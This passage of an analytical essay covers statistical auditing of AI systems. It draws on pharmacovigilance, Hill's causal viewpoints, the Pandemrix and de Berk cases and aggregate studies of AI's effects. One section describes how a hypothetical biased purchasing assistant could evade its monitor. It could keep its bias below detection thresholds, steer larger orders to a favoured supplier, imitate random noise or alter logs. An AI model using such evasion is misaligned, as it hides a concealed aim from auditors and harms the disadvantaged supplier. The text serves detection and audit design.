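Ordinary bugs can also push results in one direction. All three Claude Code changes were meant to reduce delays or unnecessary text, and all three made the product worse. An investigator looking for a motive could have suspected Anthropic of reducing reasoning to save computing. However, the idle-session bug fits that motive poorly because it also stopped the tool from reusing stored text. Reprocessing that text took more computing, and Anthropic believes this made customers reach their usage limits faster.

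Intent can also be a matter of degree. Anthropic tested medium effort before making it the default and found that it gave slightly less intelligent results. The company accepted this in return for faster answers, then reversed the decision when users objected. It expected some loss of quality, but there is no sign that it wanted to make the product worse.

A system's goal may also benefit nobody in particular. Suppose developers reward the purchasing assistant for completing orders quickly, and A's website happens to need fewer clicks. The assistant would learn to favour A in close cases. A would gain, but investigators would find nothing suspicious in its finances or its relationship with the provider. If B's website were faster for some products, the assistant would favour B for those, and its errors might seem to have no overall direction even though it consistently put speed before its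 users' interests.

The hardest case is a system that adapts to its monitor. It could limit its bias to 0.25 points, which the CUSUM chart described earlier would take 139 weeks on average to detect. It could also split the orders evenly but send the larger ones to A. If A and B each receive 500 balanced orders, but A's orders average $1,100 and B's average $900, A gets 55% of the money. No chart of order counts would show this, so auditors should keep some of their measures secret and change them periodically.

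Careless attempts to imitate noise can also expose a system. In 2,500 balanced orders, chance should move A's count by about 25 in a typical week. An unbiased assistant would land within five orders of an even split in about 17% of weeks, and the chance of it doing so ten weeks in a row is about 1 in 40 million. A record that is too even therefore suggests that something is correcting it. The correction might be innocent, since a developer could have told the assistant to divide balanced orders equally. A more capable system could avoid this kind of detection by reproducing the right amount of variation.

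### Evidence of intent

Totals can show the direction of a bias but not its cause. Investigators need evidence from the model, its training and its logs to distinguish a concealed aim from a listing fault or a training accident.

Investigators can rerun stored orders with the list shuffled to test for a listing fault. To test for a training accident, they can check whether A was the better choice unusually often in the training examples, then retrain a copy of the model without that imbalance. For evidence of a concealed aim, they can look for behaviour that makes little sense unless the system is protecting its bias, such as altering a log or restoring a ranking rule that engineers had removed. A false explanation for choosing A would be weaker evidence, because models' stated preferences often differ from their choices.

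The Claude Code investigation relied on this kind of inside access. Anthropic found the effect of the length instruction by removing lines from the model's standing instructions and measuring the result. The idle-session bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm it. When Anthropic later gave the relevant code to Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

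Customers' reports helped start that investigation, but customers couldn't have finished it because they had no access to the code or to records of why engineers had changed it. They still have to take the company's word about its motives. The PCAOB standard partly addresses this problem. When auditors assess the risk of fraud, they must consider missing evidence of how a company tested changes to its programs and any refusal to let them see key electronic files. A provider that refused to release the purchasing assistant's change history might only be protecting trade secrets, but the auditor would have no basis for ruling out a deliberate bias.

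## When does a statistical signal justify a causal claim?

An alarm about supplier A's surplus gives an auditor a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the purchasing assistant caused the surplus. Drug regulators also have to establish cause after an alarm, and they have a written procedure for doing it.

### From alarm to decision

In drug regulation, a *signal* is information that suggests a new and possibly causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, and that is likely enough to be real to justify checking. Cutroneo and colleagues quote this definition, which CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, adopted in 2009. Under it, a reporting ratio above a threshold is not enough by itself to count as a signal.

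The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) assigns each step to someone:

| Step | Who is responsible | What they decide | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The company or authority that found the signal | Is the evidence strong enough, and new enough, to justify further analysis? | Not fixed |
| Confirmation | One member of the EU's drug safety committee, or a lead country | Should the whole committee look at it? | 30 days |
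| Assessment | The committee, led by a member it appoints | Is there a new or changed risk? | Usually two months for the company to send data and two more to assess them |
| Recommendation | The committee | What should change, if anything? | At the committee's next meeting |

During validation, reviewers remove duplicate reports and check whether the illness began at a plausible time, whether something else could explain it and whether higher doses led to more reactions. Throughout the process, they give a signal higher priority if the harm is severe or irreversible, or if many people take the drug, but they also consider what patients would lose by stopping treatment.

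The committee can ask for a new study, change the drug's leaflet, start a wider review or just continue routine monitoring. The guideline calls a signal "refuted" when reviewers can't establish a causal link at that point, so later evidence can reopen a closed case.

According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), companies stopped sending validated signals to the authorities on a separate form in August 2025. They now handle these signals internally, update the product information and report in periodic reviews.

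An AI audit could use most of this. Validation would check for redrawn product categories, late invoices and other faults that can look like a bias. The auditor should also name in advance who may close a case, and that person shouldn't work for the assistant's provider.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

Assessment still requires a way to judge causes. The best-known one comes from a lecture by Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, starts where a significance test stops, with an association that chance is unlikely to explain, and offers nine viewpoints from which to study it:

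| Viewpoint | Question | One of Hill's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the difference? | Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers |
| Consistency | Have different people found it in different ways? | 36 inquiries of two different kinds linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Is the effect confined to certain people and outcomes? | Welsh nickel refiners had more cancers of the lung and nose, but not of other sites |
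| Temporality | Which came first? | A job may promote tuberculosis, or people prone to tuberculosis may choose the job |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more of the effect? | Lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked each day |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | In the 18th century, nobody could explain why chimney sweeps developed scrotal cancer |
| Coherence | Does it fit the other known facts? | Lung cancer became more common as smoking did |
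| Experiment | Does removing the suspected cause help? | A workshop cuts its dust and sees whether workers fall ill less often |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence should suffice against another drug taken in pregnancy |

Hill meant his nine viewpoints to help answer a single question, whether any other explanation is at least as likely as cause and effect. None of the nine can settle the matter, and Hill required none of them. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* notes the irony that the lecture became famous as a checklist, which Hill never meant it to be. Even a recent review that sets out to use the viewpoints as Hill intended, *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, says that he made an exception for temporality and required it. The lecture contains no such exception, although most epidemiologists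 would now require temporality.

In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) compared Bradford Hill's viewpoints with newer methods of causal reasoning. They keep temporality but find little use for coherence or analogy. They suggest replacing specificity with negative controls, since most causes have many effects. They also warn that a dose-response gradient can easily come from a third factor that rises with the exposure.

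Consistency across studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies may all share the same flaw. Hill gave the example of asking surgical patients about recent domestic crises. A man with a perforated ulcer goes to hospital at once even if his wife has just left him, but a man with a hernia might postpone the operation. Recent crises would therefore appear more common among ulcer patients, however often researchers repeated the study.

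### Three rivals to the assistant

Suppose the provider releases a new version of the purchasing assistant in March, and A's share of balanced orders rises from 50% to 51%. Three other things happen that month. A cuts its prices, but the software that labels orders as balanced still uses February's prices. The firms receive a new product catalogue with longer descriptions of A's goods. Some firms that have always liked A also start using the assistant, and their managers often overrule it in A's favour.

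**Strength** is nearly useless here because the effect is so small. Hill argued that anything else that could explain smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer would have to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers would easily notice it. According to Shimonovich and colleagues, GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, treats a doubling of risk as the start of a strong association. The assistant multiplies A's orders by only 1.02, far less than either. The price cut could account for the whole surplus if it raised A's chances from 50% to 70% in one balanced order in twenty.

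**Specificity** doesn't help much either, since the assistant buys everything from paper to printers and many things affect A's sales. Negative controls, such as orders that people place without the assistant, are more useful because the price cut would raise A's sales there too.

**Temporality** looks like the strongest viewpoint for AI, because the provider knows to the second when each version went live. But the date of the effect is much less certain, because a CUSUM chart can't separate four events in one month. A staggered rollout would make it much easier to rule out the price cut and the catalogue as causes.

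The **gradient** is strong too, because the auditor can check in the firms' logs whether A gained most where the assistant handled the most orders. But a third factor could also explain this pattern, since the firms that rely on the assistant most might be the new ones that already liked A. The auditor can leave those firms out, or the provider can randomly set the fraction of each firm's orders that the assistant handles.

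**Consistency** across firms and product categories would help to rule out one odd customer. It wouldn't rule out the catalogue, which every firm received.

**Plausibility**, **coherence** and **analogy** are too easy to satisfy. Tests have found unintended preferences in many shopping agents, so a lean toward A is plausible, but so is a customer responding to a lower price. A missing mechanism shouldn't count against the claim. Tempest-Walters points out that Hill and the physician John Snow identified causes of disease without knowing how they worked, and proposes to study AI the same way. Their precedent suits large effects better than small ones, because a 2% difference could much more easily have another cause. In the cholera figures that Hill quotes from Snow, houses with sewage in their water had 14 times the death rate of houses without it.

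That leaves **experiment**, which Hill thought might provide the strongest support for a causal claim. Whoever controls an AI system can nearly always make full use of experiments, which drug regulators can rarely do.

### Withdrawal and re-exposure

Doctors who suspect a drug of causing a rash can stop it and see whether the rash fades, which is called *dechallenge*. If they give the drug again and the rash returns, that is a positive *rechallenge*. The European guideline counts both as supporting evidence, but neither is conclusive, since many rashes come and go anyway. Doctors also can't ethically repeat a dose that nearly killed someone, and dechallenge is uninformative when the illness is permanent or the exposure was a single vaccination.

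The closest AI equivalent is a **rollback**, in which the provider restores the old version and watches whether A's share returns to 50%. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update, though as a remedy and not as a test. Reaching 80% power for the purchasing assistant would take about 16 weeks with each version. A rumour about supplier B could mislead the auditor if it began or ended at the same time as the rollback. The provider can guard against this by choosing at random which 16 of 32 weeks use the new version, because hardly any outside event would follow that pattern. Random weeks work less well if the bias outlasts the version, for example because firms sign long contracts with A.

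A **replay** is faster. The provider runs the same stored orders through both versions and compares their choices. Prices, catalogue and customers are identical, so they can't explain a difference. Suppose the new version switches to A in 1.5% of orders and to B in 0.5%, a net lean of 1 percentage point towards A. About 1,600 orders are enough to detect this, because the versions agree on the other 98% and those orders add no noise. Comparing separate sets of orders would take 39,000 for each version.

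Replay can also test the catalogue. The provider runs the orders four times, with each version reading each catalogue:

| A's share | Old catalogue | New catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 50% |
| New version | 50% | 51% |

In these invented results, the bias appears only when the new model version uses the new catalogue, perhaps because that version gives more weight to long descriptions. Either rolling back the model or restoring the old catalogue would remove the bias. An auditor who tried only the rollback would blame the model alone. Epidemiologists are used to causes that work only in combination, and in such cases it is useful to ask which part is easier to change.

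Replay has its own weaknesses. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so the provider should first run the old version twice and measure how often its answers differ. The stored orders must include all the information the assistant received, such as the contents of web pages that have since changed. And a replay measures only the assistant's choices, not whether managers would have overruled them or how the suppliers would have responded.

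The provider can include the managers by randomising which version handles each new order. This takes about 78,000 orders, or 31 weeks. Like a holdout, it misses any effect on the whole market.

Together these experiments are better than anything available for drugs, since nobody can give the same patient the drug and a placebo at the same moment. Outsiders usually can't run them, because they may have neither the stored orders nor the old version, and often can't tell which system to test. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) notes that people who see an AI-written health claim on social media may never learn what produced it, and that nobody else sees the conversation when someone runs an open model privately. That makes it nearly impossible to link a later illness to one AI answer. Outsiders are left with the kind of evidence that vaccine researchers had in 2010.

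### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

From October 2009, more than 30 million people received Pandemrix, the main swine flu vaccine used in European countries. *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase* (Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues, 2012) reports that the European Medicines Agency's list of illnesses to watch for after the vaccination did not include narcolepsy, a rare, lifelong disorder that causes sudden sleepiness and often attacks of muscle weakness.

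Doctors were the first to suspect a link between H1N1 vaccination and narcolepsy. *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later* describes how the Finnish neurologist Markku Partinen suspected it in one child in December 2009. Finnish neurologists discussed it in February 2010, but the public did not hear of it until August, long after the vaccination campaigns had ended.

The European review of a possible link between a flu vaccine and narcolepsy opened on 27 August. By 17 September, health professionals had sent in 81 reports, 64 from Sweden and Finland, according to Sleep Review's *Evidence Insufficient to Draw Link Between Flu Shot and Narcolepsy*. The European Medicines Agency's committee judged that it couldn't tell whether there was a link, and left the vaccine in use. This caution was reasonable, since the agency's *Assessment report* mentions that some clusters of cases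 came from single reporters, as one would expect if a few worried doctors were looking hard for cases.

Finland had records of who had received the vaccine, so researchers could compare narcolepsy rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children instead of just counting reports. Nohynek and colleagues followed every Finnish child born from 1991 to 2005. Narcolepsy began at a rate of 9.0 per 100,000 person-years among the vaccinated and 0.7 among the unvaccinated, a ratio of 12.7 (95% interval 6.1 to 30.8). That amounted to one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated children.

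The dispute was about whether publicity had inflated the measured risk. Narcolepsy often goes undiagnosed for years, and parents who had read about the vaccine might take a sleepy child to the doctor sooner. If doctors had diagnosed 60% of the vaccinated cases but only 30% of the unvaccinated ones by the end of a study, a true risk ratio of 8 would be measured as 16.

Nohynek and colleagues had anticipated this. They ended their main analysis on 15 August 2010, the day before the media coverage began, and dated each case from the first recorded visit about sleepiness instead of the diagnosis. The increase also remained in most of their checks with a cut-off in February 2010, when only a small group of doctors had heard of the suspicion.

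In *Application of Probabilistic Multiple-Bias Analyses to a Cohort- and a Case-Control Study*, Bollaerts, Shinde and colleagues (2016) simulated the combined effect of several biases. Several of them worked for GSK, which made the vaccine. Their corrections lowered the Finnish ratio from about 14 to 6 and a French one from 5.4 to 1.9. The corrected French result was compatible with no effect. Much of the Finnish correction rested on the assumption that the study had found about 92% of the vaccinated cases but only 34% of the unvaccinated ones.

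Researchers could test an assumption like that later, because the missing cases should eventually turn up. Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*, went back to three English sleep centres eight years after the vaccinations. Experts settled each uncertain diagnosis before the researchers asked whether the child had been vaccinated. The risk in the first six months after vaccination was 8 times the normal level, compared with 16 times in an earlier English study. The critics were therefore right about the bias, but it explained only part of the association.

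In 2011, nobody could also tell whether the vaccine had only hastened narcolepsy in children who would have developed it anyway. If it had, vaccinated children should have had fewer cases than normal in later years. In longer follow-up, their risk returned to normal after a year and stayed there, although the numbers were too small to rule out a slight dip.

The estimated number of extra cases rose from 1.9 to 2.9 per 100,000 doses because the new study included children with late diagnoses, even though the relative risk fell. Of 18 vaccinated children who fell ill within a year, Stowe and colleagues attribute about 15 to the vaccine, but nobody can say which 15. Only about 2% of A's orders are attributable to the purchasing assistant, so blaming it for any particular order would nearly always be wrong.

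Researchers accept that Pandemrix causes narcolepsy, although it remains unclear how. *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* reports no increase after Arepanrix, a similar vaccine made in Canada, though Stowe and colleagues cite a Quebec study that did find one. Researchers accept the link for Pandemrix because studies with different designs found it in several countries and the cases closely followed vaccination. The effect was also too large to be explained by a bias that doubled it, whereas a bias of 2% could explain all of a 2% effect.

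### Lucia de Berk

In September 2001, a baby died unexpectedly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Colleagues had noticed that the nurse Lucia de Berk was often present when patients died or needed resuscitation. The hospital searched its records for other suspicious incidents and went to the police. A court wrongly convicted de Berk and sentenced her to life in prison in 2003, and an appeal court wrongly found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders in 2004.

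An expert witness had told the first court that the chance of such a coincidence was 1 in 342 million. He started with eight incidents on one ward, all of which happened while de Berk was on duty. She had worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts. If incidents fell on shifts at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 9 million. The expert multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because the coincidence could have happened to any of them. He then multiplied the result by the probabilities from two wards at another hospital where de Berk had worked.

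Multiplying p-values in this way makes anyone who changes jobs look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each of 20 wards would get a combined value of about 1 in a million. A standard method of combining the three results gives about 1 in 1.6 million.

That probability is still tiny, so the more serious error was in how incidents were counted. Doctors had originally considered several of the deaths natural and reclassified them after suspicion fell on de Berk. The people who decided what counted as an incident knew she was the suspect, and they looked hardest at her shifts. If they had found four more incidents on other nurses' shifts, the probability would have risen from 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 30,000. The ward may not have had any excess deaths at all. Six patients died there in the three years when de Berk worked on it, and seven in the three years before. By contrast,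 Harold Shipman's patients had over 200 more deaths than expected.

Even if the figure of 1 in 30,000 were correct, it would not be the probability that de Berk was innocent. Suppose one nurse in a million murders patients. Among a million nurses, there would be one murderer and about 33 innocent nurses with a cluster that striking, so a nurse picked out by the cluster alone would be innocent 97% of the time.

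The appeal court said it relied on medical evidence that the baby had died of digoxin poisoning, not on the statistical calculation. It accepted weaker evidence for the other deaths because it considered the first ones proven. Experts later found that the baby's death could have been natural. Without proof of poisoning, the remaining evidence was too weak to support the convictions, and a court acquitted de Berk in April 2010.

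The Royal Statistical Society's 2022 guidance on such cases, *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, points out that most murder trials begin with a known murder, while here investigators must first establish whether there was a crime. They should look for innocent reasons why a nurse might be present at many deaths, such as working more hours or caring for the sickest patients. Those who judge whether a death is suspicious should not know who was on duty. Stowe and colleagues' experts worked under a similar rule, and an AI auditor can do the same by hiding which orders the assistant handled from whoever decides which ones were balanced.

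Murderous nurses are extremely rare, but researchers find some unintended preference in most of the AI models they test. After the same statistical alarm, it is therefore much more likely that an assistant is biased than that a nurse is a murderer. The alarm is still poor evidence that somebody biased the assistant on purpose, because deliberate bias is rarer and requires proof of intent.

### Acting before the cause is certain

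Hill ended the lecture by arguing that how strong the evidence must be depends on the action we are considering. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little is lost if the suspicion is wrong. Fair evidence could justify replacing an industrial oil. Making people give up smoking or the food they like would take very strong evidence, though even then we would not have to settle every detail or answer every critic before acting.

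European regulators followed roughly this course with Pandemrix. In spring 2011, when early studies suggested a four- to ninefold risk of narcolepsy, the official advice was to weigh benefits and risks for each child, according to ECDC's *Narcolepsy following pandemic influenza H1N1 2009 vaccination*. That July the European Medicines Agency advised against giving the vaccine to people under 20 unless seasonal flu vaccine was unavailable. The full Finnish study appeared eight months later, and the argument about bias went on for years. Waiting for that argument to end would have exposed more children to Pandemrix for little benefit, because another vaccine was available by then.

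The earlier delay also did harm. Britain used Pandemrix again in the winter of 2010–11, when it was short of seasonal vaccine. At the rate Stowe and colleagues later estimated, every 100,000 doses given to children would have caused about three cases of narcolepsy. But withdrawing the vaccine during the pandemic itself, because of one neurologist's suspicion, could have caused more deaths than it prevented.

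The same reasoning gives rough thresholds for the purchasing assistant. Suppose the bias, if real, costs supplier B $100,000 a month, and going back to the old version costs the firms $10,000 a month in slower service. If a dollar counts the same whoever loses it, a rollback is worthwhile when the chance that the new version is causing B's loss exceeds 10%. Publicly accusing the provider of rigging the assistant requires more certainty. If a true accusation would do $100,000 of good and a false one $1.9 million of harm, the auditor should be at least 95% sure before making it.

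An auditor can therefore be right to ask for a rollback immediately but wait months before accusing anyone. It would be better still to roll back only a randomly chosen half of the firms at first. This halves the protection for a while, but it keeps a comparison group, which a full rollback would eliminate, and with it the best chance of finding out whether the new version was the cause.

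## Which AI effects have been found in aggregate data?

Researchers have looked for AI's effects in aggregate data on scientific writing, petrol prices, employment and software security. In each case, the software did roughly what its users wanted or made ordinary mistakes, so none of these is a case of a misaligned AI. But they show how much data, time and argument it takes to find an effect, even one far larger than the purchasing assistant's.

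### Words in scientific papers

Statisticians estimated the death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing all deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The difference, called *excess mortality*, can be calculated without knowing what killed any particular person. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to words.

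Researchers counted how many of 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, contained each word in each year from 2010 to 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. To estimate how common each word would have been in 2024 without it, they extended a straight line through the word's 2021 and 2022 frequencies. For a word in 4% of abstracts in 2021 and 5% in 2022, they would expect 7% in 2024. If a word was becoming rarer, they assumed the decline had stopped, which makes the estimated excess smaller.

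In 2024, the word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many PubMed abstracts as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. PubMed adds over a million abstracts a year, so the random error in these shares is at most about 0.05 percentage points.

Words also go in and out of fashion, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. Up to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than 1 percentage point. The pandemic produced larger jumps, almost all in subject-matter words such as "coronavirus". In 2024, the words that jumped were almost all style words, mostly verbs and adjectives such as "underscores" and "crucial". This pattern is a fingerprint in the climate scientists' sense because a writing tool changes the wording of papers on every topic, whereas a new research topic brings new nouns.

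If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, at least 5.2% of abstracts were processed with a language model. Counting abstracts that contain any of several such words raises this minimum. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues therefore put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%, or about 200,000 papers a year.

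The true share was probably much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for AI-edited texts that would have contained the word anyway and so add nothing to the excess. In December 2025 "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, when the old trend predicted 33%. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so the AI share is at least 17/67, or 25%. In general:

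AI share ≥ (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

Holzwarth and colleagues looked for the set of words that gives the highest minimum for the share of AI-edited texts. They treat that minimum as an estimate of the actual share, because nearly every AI-edited text should contain at least one word from a large enough set. In 1.2 million full papers, the share with signs of AI-assisted writing was 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025. For abstracts alone, the 2024 share was 31%, more than double the earlier minimum, though the two figures come from somewhat different collections of papers.

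The baseline becomes less reliable every year, because people may pick up the words that AI overuses, or avoid them once they become notorious, as happened with "delve". A given change in people's habits affects low estimates more than high ones. Suppose 80% of human-written papers would contain a marker word, and 86.2% of all papers do. The formula then gives an AI share of 31%, but if people's own habits had raised the 80% to 83%, the correct share would be 19%. If 97.8% of all papers contained a marker word, the same change would lower the estimate only from 89% to 87%. Recent estimates are higher and therefore less sensitive to a change of a given size, but habits have also had more time to change.

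Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, tried the method on 398,296 Korean abstracts. Lee first tested it with false ChatGPT launch dates in earlier years and found an excess of up to 2.9 points for a set of words. The real excess was absent in 2023, began in late 2024 and reached 33 points in the first eight months of 2026. Holzwarth and colleagues' formula gives an AI share of 72% for the 2026 data. But when Lee kept only the words that three language models all classed as style, the excess fell to 14.7 points. The change is far too large to be noise, but its estimated size depends heavily on how it is measured.

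The researchers used an effect of AI to estimate how much AI was used, whereas an auditor of the purchasing assistant already knows how much it was used and is looking for the effect. The researchers can't tell which papers had AI help, or whether the help made them better or worse.

### Prices at German petrol stations

In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices automatically, using data such as past prices, competitors' behaviour and the weather. No public record showed which stations had it, so the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred adoption from the prices.

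*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of research on pricing software, describes how researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software. They looked for dates when the number of a station's price changes, the size of those changes, or the station's delay in reacting to a rival shifted abruptly. They treated stations with such shifts as adopters.

An owner might buy the software just when local business was improving, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The economists instead used adoption across a whole brand as an *instrument*, something that changes a station's chance of adopting but should not otherwise affect its margin. If head office buys the software for hundreds of stations, the decision probably has little to do with local conditions at any one of them. The method fails if head office changed its pricing strategy in other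 ways at the same time.

Margins over the wholesale price rose by about 9% at adopting stations with local competitors but did not rise at those without any. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a 28% increase in places with just two stations when both had adopted. These figures come from the economists' 2020 working paper, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

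A driver would hardly notice a 9% rise in the margin. If a station earns 8 cents a litre over the wholesale price, the increase is 0.7 cents, or about 0.5% of a €1.40 pump price.

The stations without competitors are a rough negative control. If the software had only become better at predicting demand, it should have raised their margins too. Instead, margins rose only at stations with a competitor, and rose most where the competitor also had the software, which suggests weaker competition. Margins also took time to rise after adoption, which would fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other.

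Of the two reviews, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, while *Algorithmic collusion* treats it as weak evidence. The more cautious reading seems better to me.

The economists did not see the software or its instructions, and a break in pricing behaviour can have other causes, such as a new manager. Rivals that bought similar software might also have stopped undercutting each other even if the software learned nothing. If the programs did learn to avoid price wars, this still served the owners' aim of making money, at drivers' expense.

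### Young workers in exposed jobs

The dispute over AI and entry-level jobs began in August 2025 with a study of American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends that study to June 2026. It uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that appear in the records for the whole period.

Researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, young people's employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more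 of them.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The headline figure in the first version of the study was 13%, but it came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so comparing it with 19% would overstate how fast the gap grew.

Other economists have proposed causes besides AI, including interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In the latest data, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates changes this to 17.8 points. The adjustment may be incomplete, though, because the sensitivity measure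 predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

Another objection, made in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026), is that the decline started too early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. This reversal was roughly complete by November 2022, and it doesn't explain the other 17 points.

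Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the 18-point gap to 9 points. In a second sample, which only requires firms to have been present since 2021, the adjustment shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic damaged graduates' training or job prospects, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. These explanations are hard to separate, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

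National surveys also show a much smaller change. For 2022 to 2024, ADP's payroll records show a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed fifths. The American Community Survey shows a gap of 2 points, with a 95% interval from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage. That interval excludes 13, so sampling error in the survey can't explain the difference. Changes in how the government weights the survey may explain a little of it, since the unweighted gap is 4.7 points. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, so ADP's clients may not represent the whole country.

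Some of the studies that find no disruption measured employment across all ages. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Chandar found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in another national survey. Dominski and Lee estimate in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) that total employment in exposed occupations changed by −1.9%, with a 95% interval from about −4.7% to +1%. But if people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of these jobs, a 19% shortfall among them lowers the total by only 1.5%, so dilution would make even this large loss hard to detect in the total.

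Dominski and Lee find the decline among young workers in office support and customer service, not in the technical occupations where AI's abilities advanced most. AI could still have caused this decline, since much of that office work is routine, but the pattern doesn't fit a simple rule that more capable AI means fewer jobs.

Some of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' evidence points more directly to AI. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to work alongside them. They are also steepest in the states with the highest Claude use, although those states may differ in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. The fall in young people's employment at ADP's clients is well established, and AI plausibly caused part of it, but nobody has shown how much.

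### Security flaws in AI-written code

Software development leaves better records than most human activity. Developers save their work in *commits*, and a project's history shows who changed each line and when. Public catalogues list known security flaws, each with a CVE number. In principle, an investigator can trace a flaw to the commit that introduced it and ask whether AI wrote the code.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for security flaws caused by AI-written code. According to the lab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the software starts from the commit that fixed a flaw, traces the flaw back to the commit that introduced it, and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature. A language model then checks whether the AI-written code caused the flaw. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the project scanned 46,831 security advisories and found 78 flaws that it could link to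 AI.

That is 0.17% of the advisories, but the percentage means little because only 24% of them came with a fix that the software could trace. Among those, the share is about 0.7%. Many AI tools also leave no trace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that Claude Code signs its commits, while GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions leave no signature. A count by tool would therefore make Claude Code look worse than Copilot even if their code were equally safe.

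Hanqing Zhao, one of the project's researchers, told The Register that the count is a lower bound and not a ratio (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). Zhao's example is OpenClaw, a program with more than 300 advisories that AI appears to have largely written. The team could confirm only about 20 cases because someone had removed most of the signs of AI use. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimates that the real number is 5 to 10 times the confirmed one.

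The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could be due to more AI-written code, worse code, more signatures or more people searching for flaws. The number of people and programs searching has certainly grown. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that new CVEs are running more than 46% above the forecast for the year, partly because AI helps to find them. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports 1,061 flaws found by AI in the first half of 2026, which is a separate category from flaws written by AI.

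Nobody could detect the effect of AI-written code in the total, which differed from its forecast by 46%. Even ten times the radar's count would be 780 flaws, or 1.7% of the advisories it scanned.

Comparing rates of flaws per line of code avoids this problem. *SWE-chat* (2026) used the scanner Semgrep to check code before and after each commit and counted new security warnings. There were 0.47 per 1,000 lines in "vibe-coded" commits (where an AI agent does nearly all the writing), 0.15 when people and AI worked together, and 0.12 when people worked alone. If the warnings are independent, the earlier sample-size formula implies that detecting the difference between 0.47 and 0.12 would take about 38,000 lines of each kind of code. Detecting a 2% increase over the human rate would take about 330 million lines of each.

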